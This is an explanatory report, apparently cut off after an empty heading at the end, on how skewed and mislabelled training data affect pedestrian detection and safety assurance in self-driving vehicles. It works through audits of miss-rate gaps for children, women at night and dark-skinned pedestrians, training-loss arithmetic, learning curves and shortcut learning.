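# Skewed data and safety assurance in self-driving vehicles and robots

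## What a self-driving system learns from data, and what safety assurance asks of it

Self-driving vehicles steer and brake using software that engineers train on recorded examples, such as street images in which people have marked the pedestrians and logs of how human drivers behaved. Robots that work among people rely on similar training. The software tends to perform worse in situations that the recordings rarely include, such as snowfall, unfamiliar streets, or encounters with children and wheelchair users. Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, and for these systems much of that work concerns the data.

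Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight published pedestrian detectors (programs that draw boxes around the people in an image) on street scenes from vehicle-mounted cameras in Europe and the United States. The images contained 19,524 adults and 591 children whose age group the researchers had labelled. YOLOX, a fast general-purpose detector, missed 12.64% of the adults and 42.47% of the children, and the other seven also did worse on children. These are research models that anyone can download, and their miss rates on still images do not translate directly into how often a car on the road would fail to brake for a child, because braking also depends on many steps after the image is captured.

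### From a camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a child steps off the kerb sixty metres ahead and the car's camera captures a frame. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), by Richard Hawkins, a safety engineer at the University of York, describes how a road-sign detector processes a camera frame, and the steps for a pedestrian are much the same. Software first cleans the frame by evening out the light, removing sensor noise and resizing the image. It may also reject a frame that is too dark or too noisy, which can put the vehicle into a safe fallback mode. A learned model then detects the objects in the frame and returns the corner coordinates of a box for each one, with a class label such as "pedestrian". Tracking software combines the boxes from successive frames with data from other sensors in a database of objects, and estimates each object's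 position and motion. The database has limited room, so the software has to merge some entries and discard others.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the remaining steps in a conventional system. A prediction module forecasts the path of each tracked road user over the next several seconds. A planning module chooses a trajectory for the car that avoids those paths, and a control module turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. If each step works, the system draws a box around the child, tracks the child, forecasts a path across the lane, and slows the car.

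If the detector misses a child in a camera image, the later steps can't use that image to predict the child's movement or avoid the child. Other sensors may still detect the child. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that lidar measures the shape of the surroundings with laser pulses, while radar measures speed and works through heavy rain and fog. The detector may also find the child in a later camera frame. If it missed the child in 42% of frames and the misses were independent, it would miss five frames in a row only about 1.3% of the time. But successive frames show the same small figure in the same light against the same background, so the cause of one miss will probably cause the next. The true chance of five straight misses therefore lies somewhere between 1.3% and 42%, and a test on single images cannot narrow that range.

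Developers differ in how much of this sequence their vehicles learn from data. Learned models now dominate detection. Older systems surrounded these models with hand-written rules, especially for planning, and newer systems have replaced many of those rules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a robotaxi in which one learned component turns camera, lidar and radar input into objects, and another predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories. A separate onboard layer, which also uses AI, then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Tesla went further in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software used a single neural network for everything from camera input to vehicle control.

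Engineers call the single-network approach "end-to-end", but the term covers a wide range of designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many end-to-end systems keep detection, tracking and prediction as learned intermediate stages and train them together to improve the final plan. Developers disagree about how far to take the end-to-end approach. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though Waymo has an interest in making that argument. For skewed data, the choice matters mainly because it affects what a tester can inspect. If a system draws boxes around the people it detects, a tester can count the children it missed. If a network goes straight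 from pixels to steering, poor learning about children may show up only in how the car drives.

### Training, testing and the scoring of a detection

To train a detector, developers feed it training data, which are images on which human labellers have drawn the correct boxes. A training program repeatedly compares the model's boxes with the human ones and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The developers use a separate set, the validation data, to compare versions of the model and choose settings. A third set, the test data, should play no part in development, because a team that keeps adjusting its model to improve a test score ends up with a score that overstates the model's performance. In Hawkins's example, the developers set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal tests, and people outside the development team build the final test set,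 which Hawkins calls verification data.

Learned planners need examples of how to drive. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-stage method in which the model first learns to copy the steering and acceleration of human drivers, then practises, partly in simulation, with rewards for outcomes such as wider safety margins. Copying works well in ordinary traffic but badly in situations that are rare in the logs. Its errors also compound, as Guan and colleagues describe. Once the car drifts away from what the human driver would have done, it reaches situations that are rare in the training data, where it makes further errors.

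A detector gives every box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system discards any box that scores below a threshold chosen by developers. If the box around a child scores 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 removes it. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 keeps that box, but also keeps more false boxes around bins and advertising boards. False boxes are a safety problem too because, as Hawkins notes, a car that stops for something that is not there increases the potential for a rear-end collision. A single threshold can also affect some people more than others. If a detector tends to give children lower scores than adults, raising the threshold will remove a larger share of the children than of the adults.

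To score the boxes that survive, a tester compares them with the human-drawn ones. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. Li and colleagues follow the standard rule and count a person as detected when this overlap exceeds 50%. A detected person is a true positive (TP), a labelled person without a sufficiently overlapping box is a false negative (FN), and a box with no person in it is a false positive. The miss rate is the share of the people really present whom the detector failed to mark:

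miss rate = 1 − TP / (TP + FN)

For YOLOX, the published miss rates and the numbers of labelled people imply the following counts, give or take a person.

| Group | Labelled people | Detected (TP) | Missed (FN) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 17,056 | 2,468 | 12.64% |
| Children | 591 | 340 | 251 | 42.47% |

The miss-rate gap is the difference between the miss rates for children and adults, which was 29.83 percentage points for YOLOX. The model was more than three times as likely to miss a child as an adult.

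Under the overlap rule, the same position error is more likely to count as a miss when the figure is small. Suppose the correct box for an adult is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the right size 10 pixels too far to the left. The two boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, an overlap of 60%, so the adult counts as detected. If the detector makes the same 10-pixel error on a child whose box is 20 pixels by 50, the boxes share 500 pixels out of 1,500, an overlap of 33%, and the child counts as missed. Some of the misses in a test like this may be such position errors, which would matter less for braking than failing to mark the child at all.

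Miss rate also does not count false positives. A detector could get a near-zero miss rate by covering the image with boxes, so comparing two detectors requires counting their false positives too. Comparing two groups under the same detector and threshold is safer. Li and colleagues did not break false positives down by group because they had labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. A box with no labelled person in it might still have contained a real person who was farther away.

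### Skewed data, groups and operating domains

In this report, data are skewed when some people, conditions or places are much rarer in them, or worse labelled, than safe operation requires. A group is any set of cases that share a property, such as night scenes, children or wheelchair users. Both training data and test data can be skewed, but the effects differ. Too few children in the training data can make a detector worse at finding them, while too few in the test data leave the tester less sure how bad it is. Children made up 2.9% of the people with age labels in the images that Li and colleagues used to test the eight detectors, but this doesn't show how many children were in the detectors' training data.

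A miss-rate gap can have causes other than skewed training data. Li and colleagues found that children's bounding boxes were generally smaller than adults', and that undetected pedestrians of any age tended to have small boxes. A small figure gives a detector fewer pixels to work with, and this would remain true even if half the people in the training images were children. Both causes probably contribute in many systems, but they call for different remedies. More pictures of children will help with skewed data, and a sharper camera or a second sensor will help with small figures.

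How much of something a dataset needs depends on where the vehicle will drive. The vehicle's operating domain, which engineering standards call the operational design domain (ODD), is the set of roads, places, weather, light and speeds for which its maker declares the system fit. Hawkins breaks part of such a domain into features with graded levels, including rain and fog from none to high, the angle of glare, and how much of a sign is obscured. A dataset without snow is adequate for a service that never runs in snow but badly skewed for one that has to run through a northern winter. Koopman and Widen (2024) stress in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that declaring a limit is not enough, because without a human driver to judge the conditions, something else, by default the vehicle itself, has to keep the vehicle inside its domain and respond safely when conditions change without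 warning.

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. In Hawkins's example, the vehicle is meant for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images of traffic signs come from Germany and were taken with a different camera. The developers check that the two cameras perform comparably and delete the images of signs that do not apply in Britain. Deleting images cannot add signs found only in Britain, or British streets in the background, so a dataset can be well balanced across its classes and still not match the roads where the vehicle will drive.

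### Hazards, requirements and the safety case

Safety engineers start from the vehicle and work back to the data. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that does not slow down as it approaches someone on a crossing. Koopman and Widen explain how car industry standards define the term. In ISO 26262, the general standard for vehicle electronics and software, a hazard comes from a malfunction. ISO 21448 widens the definition to include hazardous behaviour that arises from incomplete specifications or technical limits. A detector that misses children fits the wider definition better, since every part of it may be working as its developers intended. Both standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

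A safety requirement states what the system must do to keep a hazard under control. In an example from the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing in their correct position when the car is 50 metres away. Developers then have to restate this as something they can test on a model, such as a limit on how much larger than the pedestrian a bounding box may be. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, analysts decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, how many frames the car needs before it can respond, and how far away it must begin to brake. From these they derive a requirement to detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.

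A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. UN rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to show that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers do this largely through a safety case, which the authorities review, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explained shortly before the rules were adopted.

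A requirement about "pedestrians" doesn't specify which pedestrians it protects. Whether the system is safe enough for each group is easily confused with whether it serves the groups equally. The first is tested by comparing each group's miss rate with a fixed limit, and the second by comparing the groups' miss rates with each other. If the limit is 5%, a detector that misses 1% of adults and 4% of children is within the limit for both groups but treats them unequally. A detector that misses 30% of each group treats them equally but is unsafe for everybody. Li and colleagues test for equality, which they connect with anti-discrimination law, and a developer could satisfy their measure by making the detector worse at finding adults.

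Koopman and Widen argue that self-driving cars need more than a lower overall risk than human drivers to be acceptably safe, partly because a new technology can shift risk from some people to others. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars could reduce total road deaths in a city while killing more children than human drivers did.

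## How datasets become skewed and how training turns skew into error

A driving dataset is recorded by a few cars on set routes and schedules, so it cannot include anything those cars never pass. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, compared six public datasets that researchers use to train and test detectors. KITTI (2012), by far the most widely used when they wrote, was recorded in and around Karlsruhe in dry weather and daylight. CityPersons (2017) covers 27 cities, most of them in Germany, also in dry daylight. EuroCity Persons (2019) covers twelve countries and includes night scenes and wet roads. BDD100K (2020) covers New York and the San Francisco Bay Area by day and night.

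Bad weather is rare even in the broader datasets. Li and colleagues found hardly any fog or snow in the images they took from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K, and rain in only 277 of the 4,077 images whose weather their annotators could judge. The season can also limit what annotators are able to label. In a dataset of Beijing cyclists, annotators could not tell the skin tone of about half the people, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues attribute this to winter clothing.

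Logs of how cars drive are skewed in the same way, because most driving is uneventful. *Driving into the Future* (2023) reports that gentle steering at ordinary speeds dominates nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, and that models trained on it perform poorly on rare combinations of steering and speed. Even balancing a dataset may not reduce this skew much. The "balanced" training set in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains 125,875 scenarios, of which 82.2% show the car going straight, 3.5% a left turn and 2.7% a right turn.

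### Which frames developers keep

Nobody can label everything that a fleet records. BDD100K has more than 100,000 video clips, but its makers drew boxes on only one frame from each. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how commercial developers continually make such choices. Planners of a collection campaign start with a list of required conditions, such as countries, weather and types of road. They then look for the routes that cover the list in the fewest kilometres, so a condition missing from the list is recorded only by chance.

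Once the cars are in service, developers run what the industry calls a data flywheel. Software flags predictions that look wrong, annotators relabel those frames, and the developers retrain the model and send it back to the cars. This should collect rare cases much faster than random sampling, provided something flags the failure. Hard braking for a child the car noticed late shows up in the log, but there may be no trace of the failure when a car drives past a child on the pavement without ever detecting them. By early 2026, according to Abbaspour and colleagues, Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving. That is far more than any public dataset contains, but the mileage doesn't show how many wheelchair users are in the frames Tesla kept.

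### Who gets a label, and who gets counted

A dataset's label scheme limits which groups developers can count without going back to the images. BDD100K labels pedestrians only as "person", so its labels don't show how many are children. nuImages, a companion to nuScenes, labels children and wheelchair users separately. Schemes also differ in what they include in a person's bounding box. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, point out that BDD100K's boxes often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, whereas MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, treats these as separate objects. Labelling guides must also specify whether a person's box includes their wheelchair. A detector trained under one convention will score lower when tested under the other.

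Two teams later added ages by hand. The table gives the share of children that Li and colleagues found in their test images, then the shares of children and wheelchair users that Fernández Llorca and colleagues found among people whose bounding boxes cover at least 6,000 pixels.

| Dataset | Children, people at least 50 pixels tall | Children, boxes of at least 6,000 pixels | Wheelchair users, boxes of at least 6,000 pixels |
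|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | 4.9% (233 of 4,801) | 2.34% | 0.05% |
| EuroCity Persons | 1.9% (168 of 8,831) | 1.32% | 0.09% |
| BDD100K | 2.9% (190 of 6,483) | 0.94% | 0.08% |

The figures in the first column add up to 591 children among the 20,115 people on whom Li and colleagues tested their detectors. The two teams looked at different images under different rules, so I would not read much into the differences between their figures. Fernández Llorca and colleagues told annotators to mark a child only when the case was clear, and let them answer "unknown". In CityPersons, annotators marked 2.3% of people as children and 5.85% as "unknown", so the true share of children could be anywhere between 2.3% and 8.2%. The wheelchair figures are less uncertain. If each of the six datasets reached its planned sample size, the percentages come to about 60 wheelchair users among 90,000 people.

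The most useful counts of pedestrians by skin tone come from BDD100K. Wilson and colleagues discarded pedestrians in the training images whose bounding boxes covered fewer than 10,000 pixels, because even a single annotator gave inconsistent answers on smaller crops on different occasions. They asked three online workers to judge each remaining pedestrian and kept the label when two of them agreed. This gave 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1.

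Size filters like these remove most of the people in a dataset. BDD100K's training and validation images contain 109,777 labelled people, of whom 11,318 have boxes of at least 6,000 pixels and 6,269 have boxes of at least 10,000. The composition figures therefore describe only about the nearest tenth of pedestrians. Filtering by area also removes a larger share of children than of adults. A child two-thirds as tall and as wide as an adult fills four-ninths of the area at the same distance, and must be a third closer to the camera to pass the filter. Some of the children missing from the counts may be in the images, but too small for anyone to judge their age.

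### Labelling errors

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) sorts labelling errors into missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong classes, which affect training differently. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian, the training program treats that patch of the image as background and penalises the detector for finding the person. A misaligned box still trains the detector to find the person, but slightly in the wrong place.

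Such errors are common in KITTI. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) compared its pedestrian labels with new, carefully made ones and found at least 18% missing or inaccurate. Most of these may be inaccurate rather than missing. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) corrected 97 KITTI images, adjusting 42 pedestrian boxes and adding only three. It also added 425 cars, which the original annotators had missed mostly because the cars were far away, largely hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. If annotators overlook people for the same reasons, they will miss children more often than adults, though confirming this would require a count by age.

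Label errors are hard to correct. The semi-automated method in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* missed up to 66% of the errors, and relabelling by annotators who performed poorly could introduce more errors than it fixed.

### How an average treats a small group

The quantity that training reduces is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on each example, averaged over the training set. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the average over a population as a sum over groups, and the same identity holds for a training set:

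average loss = Σ (share of group g) × (average loss on group g)

Suppose one group makes up 97% of the cases and another makes up 3%, roughly the share of children in the images that Li and colleagues used. For simplicity, let the loss be the error rate. Suppose also that a change to the weights would cut the error on the large group from 10% to 9% but raise it on the small group from 30% to 50%.

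Before: 0.97 × 10% + 0.03 × 30% = 10.60%

After: 0.97 × 9% + 0.03 × 50% = 10.23%

The average improves by 0.37 points, so this is a better model by the only measure that training uses. The small group's error would have to rise by more than 32 points to cancel a one-point gain for everyone else.

Real training takes many small steps instead of choosing between two finished models, but a group's share of the data still matters. Each step uses a small batch of examples and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. With batches of 32 people drawn at random, 38% of batches would contain nobody from a group with a 3% share, and 98% would contain no wheelchair users, who make up about one person in 1,500.

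Even with skewed data, a large network can often reduce its error on the large and small groups at once, and much of what it learns from adults (heads, legs, gait) carries over to children. Each group's share of the data matters most when the model cannot fit both groups, or when training stops before it has. Wilson and colleagues note that a group 3.5 times as large can have up to 3.5 times as much influence on the loss. They stress that this effect comes from the design of the loss and is separate from the problem of having too few examples to learn from. When they tripled the weight on dark-skinned pedestrians, precision rose for both dark-skinned and light-skinned pedestrians. This suggests that gains for one group did not simply require losses for the other, although the test included only 100 dark-skinned people.

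### Three causes of a gap

A group can have a higher error because the model has seen too few examples of it, because the training objective gives it little weight, or because its cases are harder whatever the data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a mathematical version of much the same distinction. They split each group's expected error into three terms:

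error of group g = variance + bias + noise

Variance is the error that comes from which examples happened to be in the training set, and it tends to be large when a group has few examples. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over many such training sets, because this type of model, trained in this way, fits the group badly. Low weight in the objective adds to bias, since a model that cannot fit both groups will mostly fit the larger one. Noise is the error that no model could remove given the same inputs. For example, a child who covers twelve dark pixels may be indistinguishable from a litter bin. Careless labels act like noise too, since adding more images with the same kind of mistakes will not average them away.

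The causes can produce identical gaps on the day of the test. To separate them, a developer can train the model several times on growing amounts of data and plot each group's error. Chen and colleagues found that such curves usually fit the form

error = a × n^(−b) + c

where n is the number of training examples from the group, a and b describe how fast the error falls, and c is a floor that more data of the same kind cannot get below. The floor contains the noise and whatever bias remains.

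Two hypothetical detectors each miss 25% of children after training on 2,500 examples of children. If n is the number of such examples, the miss rate in per cent is 5 + 1,000/√n for the first detector and 20 + 250/√n for the second.

| Children in the training data | Detector short of examples | Detector facing hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 25% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 22.5% |
| 40,000 | 10% | 21.25% |

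If both detectors miss 7.5% of adults, each starts with a gap of 17.5 percentage points between its miss rates for children and adults. Training on sixteen times as many children would shrink the gap to 2.5 points for one detector and to almost 14 for the other.

It is harder to see on such a curve whether children carry too little weight in the training loss, because adding children to a dataset raises both their number and their share. A developer can separate the two effects by changing one without the other. Enlarging the whole dataset in fixed proportions gives the model more examples of children without raising their share of the loss. Multiplying the loss on children raises their share without adding images. If enlarging the dataset helps, the model had too few examples of children. If only multiplying the loss helps, the training objective gave them too little weight. If neither helps,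 the remaining possible causes are the sensor, the labels and the type of model.

In practice, the causes occur together. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict from census data whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, and compared how often it wrongly predicted that high-earning men and women earned less. The gap between the error rates for men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. Their fitted curves implied that more data would narrow the gap further, but that about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

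The floor is the least reliable part of such a fit, because at realistic dataset sizes the falling term still accounts for most of the error. Rolf and colleagues had this problem when they used curves from a small pilot sample of book reviews to decide how to divide a larger collection between two genres. Over ten repeats, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. I would trust a learning curve to show little more than whether a group's error is still falling steeply.

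### When more examples of a group do not help

Data from one group can also improve a model's performance on another, and Rolf and colleagues include a term for this effect in their curves. Its size varies widely between tasks. In a task with photographs of animals and vehicles, nearly all the improvement on each group came from its own images. In a skin-cancer task, images from older patients improved performance on younger patients, but not the other way round.

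In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models that already had some training and trained them again on eleven datasets of equal size, in which a group's share rose in steps from 0% to 100%. For some groups the share made no difference. A model that reads chest X-rays did equally well on old patients whether or not the second round of training had included any. But a model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if that round had included none of them. They found that the share matters more when two groups are far apart in the model's internal representation. If the representations overlap, what the model learns from one group applies to the other.

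These results come from medical images, coloured digits and online comments, so they don't establish whether the same is true for pedestrians. But they undermine the assumption that higher error on one group must come from having fewer examples of it. If a detector already represents a nearby child much as it represents a distant adult, adding 10,000 more images of children to the training data may barely reduce its errors.

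The evidence from driving is more about manoeuvres than people. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the benefit of extra data differed considerably between keeping a lane, changing lanes and turning, so a single curve relating driving performance to the amount of data would be misleading. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) divided its data into 23 scenario types and found that adding examples of rare types was more efficient than enlarging the whole dataset.

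### Shortcut learning

A model can also reach a low average loss through shortcut learning, in which it relies on a cue that matches the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. Skewed data encourage this because examples where the cue gives the wrong answer are rare and contribute little to the loss.

The clearest case in driving comes from the nuScenes dataset. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined planners that use only the car's own state, such as its speed and acceleration, and no camera data. These planners matched or beat planners that used cameras on the usual measures of the time, distance from the human driver's path and collision rate. When most recordings show a car going straight ahead, continuing as before is nearly always a good choice, but it is dangerous if a child steps off the kerb. A planner that receives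 both camera images and its own speed can learn the same habit without this showing in its score.

Later benchmarks have tried to close this loophole. NAVSIM removes scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, according to *Driving on Memory* (2026). A planner that had done well on nuScenes without cameras failed on the simulated benchmark Bench2Drive, whose creators attribute the failure to a smaller share of straight driving. But *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that parked vehicles have no labels in most of Bench2Drive's simulated towns, which gives a planner a new shortcut for telling parked cars from moving ones.

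Detectors can have the same problem. If almost every labelled person stands on two legs, an upright figure with legs is an excellent cue for "person", and missing wheelchair users barely raises the average loss of a detector that relies on it. More data in the same proportions would not correct this, because the cue would still work just as well. The training set needs cases in which the cue fails.

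### Why real-world frequencies are not enough

A dataset that mirrors the street, with each kind of person and situation as common as in life, is reasonable for estimating how often a system fails overall, but it has too few examples of the cases that safety depends on to be good for training. If wheelchair users make up one labelled person in 1,500, collecting 2,500 of them in such a dataset means labelling 3.75 million people. The six datasets that Fernández Llorca and colleagues studied contain about 507,000 people in total.

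Giving rare groups more than their population share of the training set can reduce the average error more than faithful sampling does. Rolf and colleagues prove this under certain assumptions, mainly that error falls along a curve of the same shape for every group and that all groups are equally hard to learn. If error falls with the square root of the number of examples, a group that makes up 3% of the population should make up about 9% of the training set. This is because returns diminish, so the hundred-thousandth example of an adult reduces error much less than the three-thousandth example of a child. The assumptions did not always hold in their experiments, but the general pattern did. In the experiment with animals and vehicles, the average error rose sharply once animals made up less than a tenth of the training set. Over a wide middle range of shares, the average barely changed, though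 each group's own error could change a good deal. A developer can therefore often increase a rare group's share without raising the average error much.

A good average is usually not enough to meet a safety requirement. Suppose a detector may miss at most 10% of children. The detector in the table above that is short of examples would need 40,000 examples of children to meet that limit. If children make up 3% of the people in the data, that means labelling about 1.3 million people. At 9%, it means labelling about 440,000.

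Dangerous moments are rarer still because they combine several uncommon things. The night images from EuroCity Persons that Li and colleagues labelled contain 68 children. If one child in a hundred is stepping into the road when photographed, the expected number of such examples in these images is less than one.

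## People whom cameras detect less reliably

Researchers audit a detector by running it on images labelled with each person's group and comparing how often it misses people in each group. Anyone can audit a public detector this way, because the audit requires neither the training data nor the developer's help. For the same reason, an audit can measure a gap between groups without showing whether it was caused by too few examples, too little weight in training or harder cases.

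### Children

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, reanalysed existing results from 33 detection methods on the INRIA Person Dataset, a set of photographs of people in streets and other urban places, by labelling each person in the test images as a child or an adult and recalculating the miss rates. Children had a higher miss rate than adults with 27 of the 33 methods, including the 24 most accurate. The average gap was 4 percentage points across all 33 methods and 7 points across the best 24, which were about 1.4 times as likely to miss a child as an adult.

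The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all tested on the same 589 people, of whom about 41 were children. If those children were hard to detect, perhaps because several were bending down, every method would do worse on them. Brandão's significance test (p = 0.043) compares miss rates across methods, so it doesn't show that another 41 children would give the same result. Brandão also did the labelling alone, and the photographs were not taken from vehicles. Most of the methods used older techniques that deep neural networks have since replaced. Only two were deep networks, and their average gap was 11 points.

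A later audit covers about fourteen times as many children. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) first released it as a preprint, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. The final version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, is the source of the YOLOX miss rates given earlier. The team tested four general-purpose detectors and four designed for pedestrians, using images from CityPersons, BDD100K and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian's age group and gender, and a third helped settle disagreements.

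In the final version, the eight detectors missed an average of 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. The preprint's average gap was almost the same, at 19.67 points. In the preprint, children had the higher miss rate in all 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and 30 of those differences were statistically significant. For the final version, Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a smaller sample of adults. The gap remained, so it does not result from comparing a few hundred children with nearly 20,000 adults, but this check does not show whether the training data were balanced.

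Both versions show a wider gap at night. In the preprint it averaged 22.05 percentage points by day and 26.63 by night, growing for five detectors and shrinking for ALFNet, CSP and PRNet, three of the pedestrian-specific models. Those three missed more than 60% of adults at night, which left less room for a higher miss rate among children. The published percentages also imply that only 71 children appeared in the night images. With so few children, chance could easily move a detector's miss rate for them by five points, so the widening is much less certain than the gap itself.

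### Women at night

In the preprint, Li and colleagues found that the detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate in daytime images (20.15% and 20.03%), but missed more women than men at night (40.05% and 36.55%). All eight detectors did worse on women at night, six of them significantly, and the final version also reports that women were missed more often at night. This comparison is based on more than a thousand people of each gender, so it is more reliable than the night-time result for children.

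The reason is unclear. Women are shorter than men on average and so appear smaller in images, but this is equally true by day. The gap also grew in the darkest images and in those with the least contrast, which suggests that poor light removes some cue that helps detectors more with women than with men. Brandão had also found an average miss rate about one percentage point higher for women, but the difference was not statistically significant.

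### Skin tone

Findings on skin tone are less consistent. Wilson and colleagues tested eight versions of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, on BDD100K's validation images. They reported average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that covers all confidence thresholds and rises when a detector finds more of the people and draws fewer false boxes. The score also depends on how closely a box must match the human-drawn one. When boxes had to overlap by 75%, the average score was 67.1 for light-skinned people and 55.9 for dark-skinned people. At the usual 50%, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors therefore found the two groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around dark-skinned people. A loose box can distort the estimate of where someone is, but this is a much smaller failure than not detecting the person.

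The validation images contained only 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people whose figures were large enough to label. With samples this small, Wilson and colleagues calculated a margin of error of about 0.08 for the light-skinned group and 0.17 for the dark-skinned group, on a scale from 0 to 1. To confirm a true gap of 0.05, they would have needed about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned people. They knew of no academic driving dataset with that many large figures.

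BDD100K's training images provided a larger second test, with 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people, because the eight models had learned from MS COCO and had never seen these images. In the results, given in an appendix, the two groups' scores were nearly equal at 75% overlap (62.0 and 62.2), and at 50% overlap the models detected dark-skinned people better, scoring 93.2 against 90.7. When the researchers excluded people who were partly hidden, the score for dark-skinned people was 3.5 points lower at 75% overlap, but no lower at 50%. According to the main text, the disparity persists on the training images, a claim that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

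In the same study's reweighting test, tripling the weight on dark-skinned people raised the score at 75% overlap from 53.5 to 58.3 for them and from 59.8 to 63.4 for light-skinned people. The gap shrank only from 6.3 points to 5.1, and heavier weights did not shrink it further. Since both groups gained, the extra weight may have helped mainly by putting more emphasis on people in general during training.

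Li and colleagues studied the question in 2023 using the same labels for BDD100K's training images. Their preprint reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, by an average of 7.52 percentage points. The preprint's title and a press release both featured this finding. In the final version, the average difference is 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant, and three of the eight detectors miss light-skinned people more often.

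The preprint's results for each detector partly explain the reversal. A positive gap in the table means the detector missed more dark-skinned people.

| Detector (2023 preprint) | Light-skinned people missed | Dark-skinned people missed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.08% | 38.78% | +30.71 |
| RetinaNet | 10.76% | 38.78% | +28.03 |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.72% | 4.31% | −2.41 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.35% | 3.68% | −2.68 |
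| ALFNet | 42.55% | 43.98% | +1.43 |
| CSP | 61.38% | 64.77% | +3.39 |
| MGAN | 52.94% | 54.88% | +1.94 |
| PRNet | 59.65% | 59.44% | −0.21 |

YOLOX and RetinaNet account for nearly all of the average gap. The mean gap for the other six detectors is 0.24 points. Those two results were odd even at the time, because everyone with a skin-tone label appears large in the image, and Faster R-CNN missed only 4% of the dark-skinned people, while YOLOX and RetinaNet missed 39% of the same group. The Faster R-CNN result also agrees with the earlier study, in which Wilson and colleagues tested a model with the same design on the same people. That model too did slightly better on dark-skinned people at 50% overlap.

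Both versions count the same numbers of adults and children, take their skin-tone labels from the 2019 study, and use the same overlap rule, so the labels and the measure seem to have stayed the same. But YOLOX missed 26.90% of adults in the preprint and 12.64% in the final version. That accounts for only a little over half of the fall in the average adult miss rate across the eight detectors, so the output of at least one other detector must have changed too. RetinaNet is the obvious candidate, though the averages aren't enough to confirm it.

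The most likely explanation is that the researchers ran YOLOX, and probably RetinaNet, with different weights, a different confidence threshold or different image processing the second time. The main text of the final version gives no reason.

The final result is more reliable, and it does not support the claim that pedestrian detectors in general miss dark-skinned people more often. For a detector that misses about 30% of people, however, the sample is too small to rule out a true difference of three or four percentage points in either direction. The night images contain only about 116 dark-skinned people, and the labels leave out anyone far from the camera. The 2019 and 2023 studies use the same labels, so any labeling mistakes affect both.

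The 2019 study's night-time scores were higher for dark-skinned people, though only 15 of them appeared in the night images. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) still cites the study as evidence of lower precision for dark-skinned people in low light.

### Posture, viewing angle and hidden limbs

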